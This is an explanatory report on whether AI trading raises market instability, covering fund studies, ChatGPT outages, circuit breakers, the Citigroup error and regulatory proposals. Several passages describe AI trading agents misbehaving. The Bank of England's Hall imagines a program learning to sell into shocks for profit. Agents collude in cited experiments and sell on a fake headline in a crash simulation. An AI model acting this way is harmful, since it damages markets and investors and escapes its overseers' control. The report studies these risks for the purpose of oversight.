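Meng and Chen searched the brochures that 1,067 investment advisers file with the SEC for terms related to AI. They classified the 702 advisers with no such terms as having no detected disclosure. For the other 365, they used an AI classifier to assess from the relevant passages whether the adviser used AI in investment research or decisions. Across all 1,067 advisers, the final count was 163 yes, 868 no and 36 unclear. They then linked the advisers to their funds' monthly returns and holdings from July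 2019 to July 2026.

The main comparison covers 601 funds from 34 advisers that disclose AI use and 1,422 funds from 168 advisers that don't. Within each group, Meng and Chen took pairs of funds from different advisers and calculated how closely the two funds' returns moved together over twelve months. They adjusted for fund size, the month and how similar the two funds' holdings were.

A separate comparison measures how much funds' sales overlapped around three periods of market stress. Suppose a fund has 60% of its money in share A and 40% in share B. If other funds holding 30% of its group's assets sold A, and funds holding 10% sold B, its sales overlap is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. The table gives the difference in overlap between AI-disclosing funds and the others.

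| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval | Funds (AI-disclosing / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return comovement | −0.140 | −0.317 to 0.037 | 601 / 1,422 |
| Sales overlap, March 2020 | 0.016 | −0.010 to 0.068 | 183 / 316 |
| Sales overlap, August 2024 | 0.041 | −0.003 to 0.068 | 333 / 865 |
| Sales overlap, April 2025 | 0.033 | −0.016 to 0.063 | 338 / 820 |

The comovement figure is in units of z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], where r is the correlation between two funds' returns. If r is 0.80 for a pair of ordinary funds, the estimate implies about 0.74 for a comparable AI-disclosing pair, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.81. A large increase in comovement therefore looks unlikely on this measure. But the adjustment for similar holdings may hide part of any effect, because AI could make funds move together by leading them to buy the same shares.

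The sample contains 6.6 million observations of fund pairs, but only 34 advisers disclosed AI use, so it provides far less independent information than 6.6 million separate observations would. Treating each fund as independent would give an interval of −0.203 to −0.077, which excludes zero. Meng and Chen reasonably prefer the wider interval, because funds run by one adviser share a label and may well share a model.

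The sales comparisons are too imprecise to settle much, because they would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.06 or more, and all three estimates are smaller. The three positive results also come from many of the same advisers, so they are not independent evidence. The labels come from current brochures, so an adviser counted as an AI user in March 2020 may have adopted AI years later. Because the holdings data are monthly, a fund that sold in a panic and bought back a week later might appear not to have traded.

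The labels are unreliable. Meng and Chen had a second AI model, Qwen3-235B, apply the same rule to the same passages, and its agreement with the first classifier was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had decided beforehand that agreement below 0.60 would count as a lack of robustness. The comovement difference was −0.275 (−0.465 to −0.086) with the second model's labels and −0.169 (−0.349 to 0.011) with a smaller model's. AI-disclosing funds had lower comovement under all three sets of labels, but one of the estimates in the sales comparison changed sign.

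Meng and Chen also examined whether investment managers' portfolios had become more alike, which the earlier paper had treated as a sign of AI adoption. They followed 1,556 managers from 2013 to 2025 and compared their active positions, or how each portfolio differed from a benchmark. The similarity of these positions rose by 228% when the benchmark was all the managers' holdings combined, but by only 28% when it was the average manager's portfolio. In a larger sample whose membership changed over time, similarity fell by 16% when measured against the average manager's portfolio.

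Much of the apparent convergence comes from a few very large companies. Portfolio similarity rose by 67% overall, but by only 13% excluding the ten largest shares. When two managers both own a share whose price triples, their portfolios become more alike even if neither of them trades.

Disclosures can identify advisers that describe themselves as AI users, and filings can show whether their funds behave differently from month to month, but neither can show whether two advisers use the same model. Meng and Chen conclude that supervisors would need the date each system came into use, its vendor and version, its data sources, the decisions it informed and any human overrides.

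### Funds that trade alike, and funds that don't

In 2024 the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, raised the concern that AI could make investors' trades more correlated. Leung, Wong and Lu (2025), of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, tested this on equity funds worldwide in *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*. They used ChatGPT to find funds whose prospectuses described using AI in investment decisions, then matched 2,698 of them with 2,374 other funds of the same age and investment focus and the closest available size. The data cover each fund's monthly trades from January 2022 to June 2024.

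When the other funds in its group raised their combined holding of an asset by 1%, a fund without AI raised its own by 0.14% and an AI-driven fund by 0.18%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and matching the funds on age, focus and size does not rule out every other explanation. A quantitative fund matched with a traditional stock-picking fund could still trade more like other quantitative funds for reasons that predate its use of AI.

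What the funds used AI for mattered more. Funds that used it to predict what assets are worth tended to trade together (0.20), as did funds that used it to measure market sentiment (0.13). But each group tended to trade slightly against AI-driven funds outside it. The two groups also behaved differently when markets were volatile.

| Type of fund | Change in risky holdings in a stressed month |
|---|---|
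| AI for predicting asset values | +2% |
| No AI | −2% |
| AI for measuring sentiment | −11% |

In terms of the feedback gain, the first group adds to the buying that restrains a fall and the last adds to the selling that deepens it. The 11% held up under two other measures of stress, while the figure for funds without AI changed sign. Among AI-driven funds, 88% used value prediction and 15% used sentiment analysis, with some using both. These percentages count funds, not money, so they don't show which group influences prices more. Most of the stressed months came during the slow decline of 2022, when interest rates were rising, so they may be a poor guide to how the same funds would act in a sudden crash.

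The returns of AI-driven hedge funds appear less alike than those of other hedge funds. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2025), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, identified AI-driven funds from the strategy descriptions of 7,896 US hedge funds. According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), the average correlation between two funds' returns was 0.021 among AI-driven funds and 0.124 among the others. If the funds' orders were as correlated as their returns, any number of AI-driven funds would be equivalent to at most 48 independent traders, and any number of the others to at most 8.

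This result calls for caution because the paper's August 2025 draft found that AI funds moved together more than other funds, while the May 2026 revision found that they moved together less. AI-driven hedge funds were also small in 2024, managing about $12bn in total. Most followed macro strategies, which bet on broad economic trends across many markets, so they had more ways to differ than funds that only pick shares. Their correlation might not stay low if they managed a hundred times as much.

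### What happens when ChatGPT stops working

ChatGPT outages offer a better experiment because server failures at OpenAI are unrelated to the share market. If trading changes when an outage occurs, the loss of ChatGPT is a plausible cause. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) used 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, which lasted about 100 minutes on average. For 2,340 shares, it compared each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the five previous trading days.

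| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Number of trades by retail investors | −6.3% |
| Effective gap between bid and ask prices | −4.4% |
| Price impact | −15% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Industry-wide volatility | −20.6% |
| Market-wide volatility | −27.5% |

He's explanation is that ChatGPT creates a form of monoculture by giving millions of individual investors a similar view, so their mistakes affect many shares at once instead of cancelling out. Consistent with this, retail selling tended to precede a fall in price that reversed within three to five days, and the reversal was weaker during ChatGPT outages.

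The most direct measure of shared trading gives much less support. Retail orders in a given share did not become significantly less one-sided when ChatGPT wasn't working. Across the whole market, the strongest common pattern in retail buying and selling accounted for 3.2% of the variation with ChatGPT and 3.0% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. It is hard to see how losing one retail trade in sixteen, with so little change in the pattern of the rest, could reduce market-wide volatility by more than a quarter.

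Chance may account for part of that fall. The study has 1.6 million observations, but all shares experience the same market-wide volatility at a given moment, so the number of outages matters far more for this result. A few unusually calm afternoons among 21 could make a large difference. He also ran a placebo test, treating each outage as if it had happened a day earlier. Retail trades fell by 2.4 per interval in that test, which was not statistically significant but was more than half the fall of 4.1 found during the real outages. Some investors probably switched to another chatbot, though, which would make the measured effects too small.

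Cheng, Lin and Zhao had already used ChatGPT outages to study trading. They found that overall trading volume fell by about 10% of its average level, according to Singapore Management University. They interpret ChatGPT's role more favourably, as helping investors to trade on information. This could also explain why spreads narrow in an outage, because market makers would then face less adverse selection. The narrower spreads are therefore consistent with ChatGPT spreading either errors or knowledge.

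Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov (2025) used individual investors' account records to study a longer interruption, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. According to He's summary, the ban increased the correlation across holdings and made portfolios more volatile, but did not affect abnormal performance. This probably means that investors diversified less without ChatGPT. The results suggest that access to ChatGPT made individual portfolios safer, but they are not evidence for or against herding because they do not measure whether different investors made the same trades.

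Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that during the ban Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The gap between bid and ask prices widened, whereas it narrowed during the US outages. Both results could be right, because an outage lasting an hour or two mainly interrupts quick trading decisions, while a ban lasting weeks also reduces the research that tells market makers and investors what a company is worth.

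### Liquidity in normal times and under stress

The evidence that automation improves markets is older and stronger than the evidence on AI. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) uses a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange, which made algorithmic trading easier by automating the publication of quotes. The exchange introduced the change for some shares earlier than others, so comparing these groups separates the effect of algorithms from other influences on the market. Algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between bid and ask prices, particularly for large companies, and quotes reflected new information sooner.

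Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, found that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, even on the most volatile days. Their trading therefore helped correct prices, at least over the few seconds for which their information was useful.

High-frequency traders supply liquidity less dependably when many shares move at once. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined very large, sudden moves in US shares. It found that high-frequency traders usually absorbed other investors' orders when a single share moved sharply, but took more liquidity than they supplied when several did so at the same time. This fits the 2010 crash, in which such firms would not hold enough contracts to absorb a large sale. A market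 maker can offset a loss on one share with gains on others, but a fall across the market puts all its positions at risk together.

None of these three studies isolates the effect of AI. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that hedge funds' use of generative AI made prices more efficient but at first widened the information gap between investors. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research by Xiumin Martin and colleagues, which found that retail trading around earnings calls resembled institutional trading more closely after ChatGPT's release. Retail investors may be making better use of the same information that professionals have. But they also do some of the buying when professionals sell, and they would buy less if both groups drew the same conclusions.

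Trading in some shares also became calmer after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. According to CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?*, Stanco and Chung compared the years before and after the launch and found lower volatility and better liquidity for companies with plenty of public information, with little or no change for others. The difference between the two groups suggests that ChatGPT may have contributed, but interest rates rose steeply in the year before the launch, so volatility might have fallen anyway.

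### The share fall of 23 February 2026

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published an essay written as if in June 2028. In its scenario, AI agents had replaced office workers so quickly that US unemployment passed 10% and share prices fell by 38%. Citrini called the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", but it spread widely over the weekend. On Monday the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by 1.7%, the S&P 500 by 1% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite by 1.1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*.

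Individual shares fell much further. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reports that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13%. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) notes that the losses were concentrated in industries the essay had described. This pattern supports the idea that the essay mattered, but investors were also worried about tariffs and about new AI tools that might compete with established software firms. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests only that the essay may have partly caused the fall.

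These accounts offer no evidence that automated trading caused or deepened the fall in prices. Fortune (2026) instead emphasises retail investors reacting to sensational stories on their phones. The fall was also not a flash crash, since it had an obvious trigger and prices did not rebound within minutes or hours.

The small fall in the index gives some reason to doubt that mechanical selling rules played a large part. The volatility-targeting fund in the earlier example sold heavily after a 4% fall, but it would sell nothing after a 1% fall, which matches the volatility it already expected. Stop-loss orders or margin calls could still have added to the much larger falls in individual software shares.

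Programs that read news might also have sold in response to the essay, as the three language models did when Wang and Saxena gave them a fake headline. Researchers can sometimes recognise such programs because they trade within milliseconds of a story, faster than a person could read it. That test would not work here, because the essay appeared while the share market was closed and people had the rest of the weekend to read it. Records identifying the account behind each order could show whether selling accelerated as prices fell and whether market makers withdrew. But researchers still could not use them to tell a fund manager who sold after reading the essay from a language-model agent that did the same.

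## How well do trading halts and order limits contain a fast crash?

The existing safeguards against a fast crash act on the size or price of an order, or on how far prices have already moved, whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose the trade. Five of them can apply in turn to an order to sell US shares: limits at the firm that decides to trade, checks at its broker, a price band at the exchange, a pause in trading of that share and a halt of the whole market.

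### The path of one order

Suppose a trading firm wants to sell 20,000 shares of a large company at $25 each, for a total of $500,000. A fault in its program turns this into an order to sell 2,000,000 shares, worth $50 million.

The first check on an order should come from the firm that sends it. In the European Union, RTS 6, a technical standard under the MiFID II rules on financial markets, requires firms that use trading algorithms to block orders that are too large or too far from the current price, and to cap the number of messages their programs send. Each firm also needs a kill switch, which stops an algorithm trading and, as Wang and Saxena note, must be able to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

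RTS 6 also requires a firm to test an algorithm away from the live market, then introduce it with limits on its orders and positions. Each year the firm must review its systems and check that they can handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. The firm cannot learn from these tests that other firms are about to make the same trade, because the tests cover only its own algorithms.

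In the United States, brokers have the main duty to screen orders. SEC Rule 15c3-5, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker with access to an exchange to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. These financial controls must stay under the broker's exclusive control, so customers cannot loosen them. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies with the rule.

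Rule 15c3-5 contains no numbers and does not mention a kill switch. If the broker sets a $10m limit on single orders, it will reject the $50m order. But if the faulty program sends 100 normal-looking orders of 20,000 shares, the broker will catch them only if it also adds up orders over short periods, which the rule allows for but does not strictly require. In June 2026 the SEC proposed conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5 as part of a plan to repeal Rule 611, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Rule 15c3-5 refers to Rule 611 only in an exception for brokers that route orders between exchanges, so the change should not affect the credit and size limits.

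If the order reaches the exchange, a price band limits how far it can move the price. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains this system, known as limit up-limit down. The band is set around a reference price, which is the average of trades over the previous five minutes. For a large company with a reference price of $25, the band is 5% either side, from $23.75 to $26.25, and no trade can take place outside it. The faulty order would use up the bids down to $23.75 and then stop. If the best offer stays at $23.75 for 15 seconds without anyone buying or cancelling it, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes.

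Trading halts across the whole market only if the S&P 500 falls far enough, and one company's shares could rarely cause such a fall. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds for the fall, all measured from the previous day's close.

| US safeguard | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Band for large companies' shares | 5% from the five-minute average | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the limit holds for 15 seconds |
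| Band for most other shares above $3 | 10% | The same |
| Band for shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| Level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | The same |
| Level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The first two levels apply only until 3:25 p.m., and each can halt the market only once a day. The bands for large companies double in width for the last 25 minutes of trading.

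Single shares were paused 10,763 times in 2025, or about 43 times a day, mostly in smaller companies. The thousand or so largest companies together had fewer than one pause a day. In about 89% of cases where a price reached its limit, no pause followed.

A steady fall can avoid the pause because the reference price follows the market. If a price falls by r% a minute, the reference price, a five-minute average, is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier, so the current price is about 2.5r% below it. Reaching the 5% limit therefore takes a fall of about 2% a minute, or slightly less because the reference price moves in steps. A share that falls 1.5% a minute for six minutes loses 9% and may not trigger a pause.

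The newest US safeguard is a set of price bands for overnight trading, which major exchanges were due to begin late on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) introduces the bands, which apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The lower limit is 20% below the official close or the last sale before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $25 and its last sale before 7:45 p.m. is at $24, it can fall to $19.20 overnight. Reaching a limit does not pause trading automatically, but the listing exchange may order a halt, which lasts until the night session ends. The SEC acknowledges that these hours have historically had less liquidity, so the widest limits will apply when there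 are likely to be the fewest orders. The exchanges plan to revise the bands once they have data.

### What a pause can do

A pause gives buyers time to arrive, which lowers the feedback gain. In the order book at the start, three funds selling 2,000 shares each would use up every bid and still have 1,000 shares left. If trading stops before they sell, and new buyers bid for 3,000 shares at $99.80 during the pause, those bids and the existing ones at $99.80 or more total 6,000 shares. US exchanges reopen with an auction, which matches orders at a single price, so all three funds could sell everything at $99.80.

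Firms can also use a halt to check their models and find out whether a headline is false or a price feed has failed before their programs trade on it. NYSE accepts cancellations during a market-wide halt, so a firm that discovers a mistake can withdraw its orders before the auction. In 2010, prices steadied after futures trading paused for only five seconds, although a pause that short could have helped only automated buyers.

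Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, used order-book data from the Nasdaq exchange to compare trading after single-share pauses with what would have been expected without them. Pauses tended to break the price trend and helped prices reflect information, but volatility and the gap between bid and ask prices were higher afterwards. Pauses seem to work by interrupting a fall and letting traders reconsider the price, though prices may swing as they do so.

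### Selling early and selling elsewhere

A limit can also make investors sell sooner. Suppose the index is down 4.5%, exchanges will halt trading at 5%, and a fund has to raise cash today. Selling immediately will cost it 0.5% more than selling patiently. If it waits, there is a 20% chance that a halt will prevent it from selling while its shares fall another 4%, an expected cost of 0.8%, so it sells now. Its sale makes a halt more likely, which gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell immediately.

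Economists call this the magnet effect because the price seems to be drawn towards the limit. The feedback gain k rises as the price nears the limit, which is when the limit is supposed to help.

The other danger is that sellers move to a market that is still open. Subrahmanyam (1994) modelled both problems in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. In the model, when a halt in one market left a related market open, traders moved to the open one, which became more volatile. US equity, options and futures exchanges coordinate their market-wide halts, according to the exchange operator Cboe. But a fund that needs cash can still sell foreign shares or cryptocurrency, and when one company's shares are paused, its competitors' shares keep trading.

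### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% move ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both limits, the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index fell from the first limit to the second in a minute or two, and the market closed after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The authorities suspended the rule from the next day.

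The China Securities Regulatory Commission's spokesman said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the fall but contributed through a magnet effect, as some investors traded early when the limit came near. The speed of the second fall is consistent with this, but also with a simpler explanation, that sell orders built up during the halt and all arrived when it ended. On 11 January, after the rule was gone, the index fell about 5% but did not reach 7%. This suggests a magnet effect, but one day without a circuit breaker and two days with one are too few to be sure.

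*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) explains why a rule that halts trading after a set fall could deepen the fall even without panic. In the paper's model, optimistic investors borrow to hold extra shares. They can't adjust their holdings once trading stops, so they have to sell these shares before the halt, and the price must fall until less optimistic investors will hold them. Because investors anticipate this, prices are lower and more volatile well before the limit is reached, which makes reaching it more likely. The model assumes that trading stays closed after the halt, so it applies better to China's 7% limit than to a 15-minute pause.

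The US circuit breakers have had one major test. Falls in the S&P 500 triggered four trading halts between 9 and 18 March 2020, as Butler recounts for the brokerage tastylive. All four were at the 7% level.

| Day in March 2020 | When trading stopped | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Within minutes of the opening | 7.6% |
| 12 | Within minutes of the opening | 9.5% |
| 16 | Almost at the opening | 12.0% |
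| 18 | Around 1 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, so the halts did not end the fall. But none led to a collapse like China's, and the index never triggered the 13% halt. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed volatility without causing harm. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) made the rules permanent. But the exchanges in the working group were assessing their own safeguard, and nobody can know how the market would have moved on those four days without it.

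The March halts are also a weak test of the magnet effect, because on three of the days the index had fallen more than 7% so soon after the opening that traders had little time to sell in anticipation of a halt. There was some evidence of selling outside the futures market. Before the opening on 9 March, the exchange-traded fund SPY kept falling after S&P 500 futures had reached the 5% overnight limit then in force.

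The design of the two systems may explain much of the difference. In China, a further fall of two percentage points after the first halt stopped trading until the next day, while in the United States a further fall of six points would have stopped it for only another 15 minutes. Sellers have much less reason to rush when they expect trading to resume soon and the next limit is some distance away. Chinese investors were also new to the rule, and many of the shares in the index had their own daily limit of 10%, which gave holders a second reason to sell early.

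### How a $58m sale became a $444bn one

A mistake can pass through many working controls, as one did at the US bank Citigroup. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, investigated the case. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58m of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the trader had entered an order to sell $444bn of shares in 349 companies.

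The table follows the order using the figures in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The $26bn is the difference between two of those figures.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58m |
| Order entered | $444bn |
| Left after the order-entry system's hard blocks | $196bn |
| Left after the trading system blocked seven orders | $189bn |
| Left after four controls suspended 242 orders | about $26bn |
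| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4bn |

The controls stopped about 94% of the order, and the trader cancelled most of the rest before the algorithm had sold it. Even so, within five minutes of the sale starting, the MSCI Europe ex UK index was just over 4% below its previous close, and several national indices dropped sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48m, and the two regulators fined it about £62m in total.

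The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why so much got through. The order-entry system produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up that displayed 18 at a time. The trader could not override 65 of them, which were hard blocks, but overrode all the others without having to scroll down. One of the overridden warnings, at the bottom of the list, concerned the order's total value, but a price feed had failed, so it showed only that the value was unavailable. The same failure made the system use −1 as the index price, so the field where the trader checked the order displayed minus 58 million, which looked like the expected number.

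A hard block on the total value would have stopped everything. Citigroup's New York desk had used one for nine years, but the London desk had none. The London system did have a hard limit of $2bn on each company's shares, which Citigroup later cut to $250m. Another control suspended an order once the share's price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets were volatile in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

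Human checks worked no better than the software. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the sale had ended. The trader found the error alone, after noticing a bet that European shares would fall when it should have been a bet that they would rise. Cancelling the order then took several attempts.

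The execution algorithm probably limited the damage most. It spread each sale over the rest of the day, so after about 14 minutes it had sold $1.4bn of the $189bn it received. The mutual fund's algorithm in 2010 had no such constraint on timing. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately without following an order through all of them. That criticism is relevant to any firm that chains several programs together, including one whose language-model agent hands orders to an execution algorithm.

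The fall may also have involved more than Citigroup's orders. If $1.4bn alone lowered the index by 4%, each $1bn lowered it by almost 3%, about ten times the figure in the earlier worked example. Trading was probably thin because of the UK bank holiday, and other programs may have sold as prices fell. The notices report only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's sales.

### Hundreds of small orders

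Wang and Saxena (September 2026) examined the opposite problem, in which no order is large enough to look like a mistake. They measured how often three language models bought or sold in different market conditions, then used those frequencies to determine how agents traded in a simulated market. Each agent managed 300 shares worth $100 each and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. Trades moved the price more when volatility was high. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

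When a false report reached agents based on DeepSeek's model, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and every run with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. The report alone lowered the price by only 0.1%. Without any false report, a large but ordinary sale led to a crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, because that model tended to sell losing positions. Agents based on OpenAI's model did not react to prices, so they did not amplify the sale.

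The next table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | False report | Ordinary large sale | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US single-share pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents act on news only if a second source confirms it | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limits on each agent's position and losses | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
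| Automatic freeze of agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange's trading pause never started in 300 runs with the false report, because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. In the crash modelled on 2010, trading paused about twice per run. The pauses helped, but they did not stop the agents from deepening the fall.

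The two most effective safeguards resemble controls that existing rules require of conventional trading firms. The loss limit barred an agent from trading once it had lost 3%, as a broker's risk limit might. The freeze, like an automatic kill switch, blocked new orders for ten minutes without waiting for the language model. How a limit works matters as much as the level at which it is set. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss order, which sells the position instead of stopping the agent, the price fell by more than half after 400 of the 450 shocks because each sale triggered others.

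The freeze is much more sensitive than anything US exchanges use. It starts when the price falls within a minute by more than three times its normal variation. In a market where random moves are about a cent a second, that threshold is at most 23 cents on a $100 share. This sensitivity causes frequent false alarms. In an hour without any shock, the freeze started an average of 0.6 times with the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Google's Gemini agents, which buy more on dips.

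The safeguards may work better in the simulation than in a real crash, because the simulated traders who buy below $100 know the true value and never run out of money, so they can restore the price once the agents are frozen. In a real crash, some of the potential buyers might be other firms' agents that have also been frozen. The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on the market's depth and the timing of the agents' decisions. In a market five times deeper, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash reliably. When agents made decisions at intervals of one to ten minutes instead of every four minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.

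### Why sound orders can pass every check

Each agent in that experiment sold shares worth $30,000. No firm or broker would reject such an order for its size, and an agent selling shares it already owns uses no credit. Yet 400 such orders add up to $12m, as much as the ordinary large sale, and reach the market in less than half the time. Firm-level checks compare an order with what is normal for one firm or customer. They can catch one faulty algorithm, but they can't catch a large group of sound algorithms selling together, whether because they share a model or follow similar rules.

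A broker could see part of the pattern if many of the agents were its customers. By September 2026 the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents could trade, according to figures that Wang and Saxena cite. But Rule 15c3-5, which exists mainly to limit the risks of providing market access, does not require a broker to check whether its customers' sales, each acceptable on its own, could together overwhelm a market. The broker also cannot see orders at other brokers.

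Loss limits and freezes contained joint selling in the simulation, where every agent had them. A real firm that adopts them alone bears the cost of false alarms while its rivals can still sell first. It also prevents only its own share of the selling, which is one reason regulators have begun to consider kill switches that would cover many firms at once.

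## What have regulators proposed for AI trading?

Regulators have written very little law specifically for AI trading. The binding rules that apply to it cover all automated trading, and most newer ideas come from speeches, consultations and research projects. They address different problems: the amplification of price falls, correlation between many programs' trades, and collusion among learning programs. A measure that helps with one problem may not help with another, or may make it worse.

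| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Problem it addresses most directly |
|---|---|---|
| China's reporting duties and speed thresholds for programme trading | Binding rule | Amplification |
| India's identifiers for retail algorithms | Binding rule | Correlation |
| UK reporting of firms' technology suppliers | Binding rule from March 2027 | Correlation |
| International sound practices for adopting AI | Guidance (consultation opened June 2026) | Failures within one firm |
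| AI stress tests | Recommendation by UK members of parliament | Amplification and correlation |
| Project Logos | Research | Correlation |
| Testing agents together and training them on the rule book | Idea | All three |
| Market-wide limits or kill switches for AI | Idea under study | Amplification |
| Public-policy aims in agents' objectives | Idea under study | Depends on the aim |
| US limits on prediction tools with conflicts of interest | Proposal, withdrawn in 2025 | None of the three |

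### Testing agents and holding firms responsible

Some of the most specific suggestions come from Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagined two trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and buys those that look cheap, while "Flo" predicts what other traders will do and trades ahead of them. Hall was giving personal views, so the suggestions are not Bank policy.

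Val might be brittle. Hall recalls an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, yet a neural network confidently labelled it a gibbon. A tiny change in market prices could similarly switch Val from buying to selling, and its manager would struggle to tell whether the switch was an error or a real discovery. Hall therefore wants firms to search for small changes that cause large responses. Ordinary stress tests can miss them, because a program that keeps its shares after falls of 3% and 4% may still sell after a fall of 3.4%.

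Flo might learn that turbulent markets are the most profitable, and then sell into a shock to make it worse. This incentive might never affect its trades on ordinary days. Hall suggests stress tests that look for such hidden incentives and also check whether the firm could bear the losses. Firms would have to repeat the tests, because retraining can overwrite what a program learned earlier.

Hall also wants firms to test programs in a sandbox with other learning programs. Existing European rules require a firm to test only its own algorithms. Firms don't have their rivals' programs, so they would have to test against imitations. A regulator could run the real programs together, but firms would have to hand them over, and they are among the firms' most valuable secrets. Even then, a short test might reveal correlated selling but miss collusion. The colluding programs in Dou and colleagues'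 experiment needed at least 20 million trading periods to settle on their strategies.

Hall also suggests stop-loss limits, which need careful wording. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, barring agents from trading after a loss helped, but stop-loss orders made the fall far worse. Hall acknowledges that similar stop-loss practices can make traders act alike.

Hall would hold a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one responsible for any harm caused by the difference between them. The manager could not excuse the harm by saying that the model departed from a simplified explanation of it. This gives firms a reason to find trading signals with deep learning but act on them through more predictable algorithms, a practice already in use that Hall considers less dangerous. But making managers responsible for their own programs doesn't cover the combined effect of many firms' programs,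 since there may be no manager who made a mistake when hundreds of sound programs sell together.

Hall returned to the subject in "Principals and Agents", a speech on 11 November 2026. Hall warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

International bodies have mostly worked on guidance for individual firms. The Financial Stability Board began consulting on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI on 10 June 2026. Its standards bind firms only where national authorities turn them into rules. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a consultation report in March 2025 on how firms use AI in capital markets and the risks involved, and left any recommendations for later. In 2024, the European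 Securities and Markets Authority told firms serving retail investors that their existing duties apply whatever technology they use.

The UK's FCA has been more willing to question its own methods. *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), a speech by its chief executive, put more emphasis on risks that spread across the system. Rathi said some areas still need detailed rules, but in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore". Rathi expects the FCA to do more "stewardship", which means helping firms through technological change and sometimes acting before legislation catches up. The speech describes a general approach and doesn't specify what a firm's trading agent may do.

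### Finding out what the programs are doing

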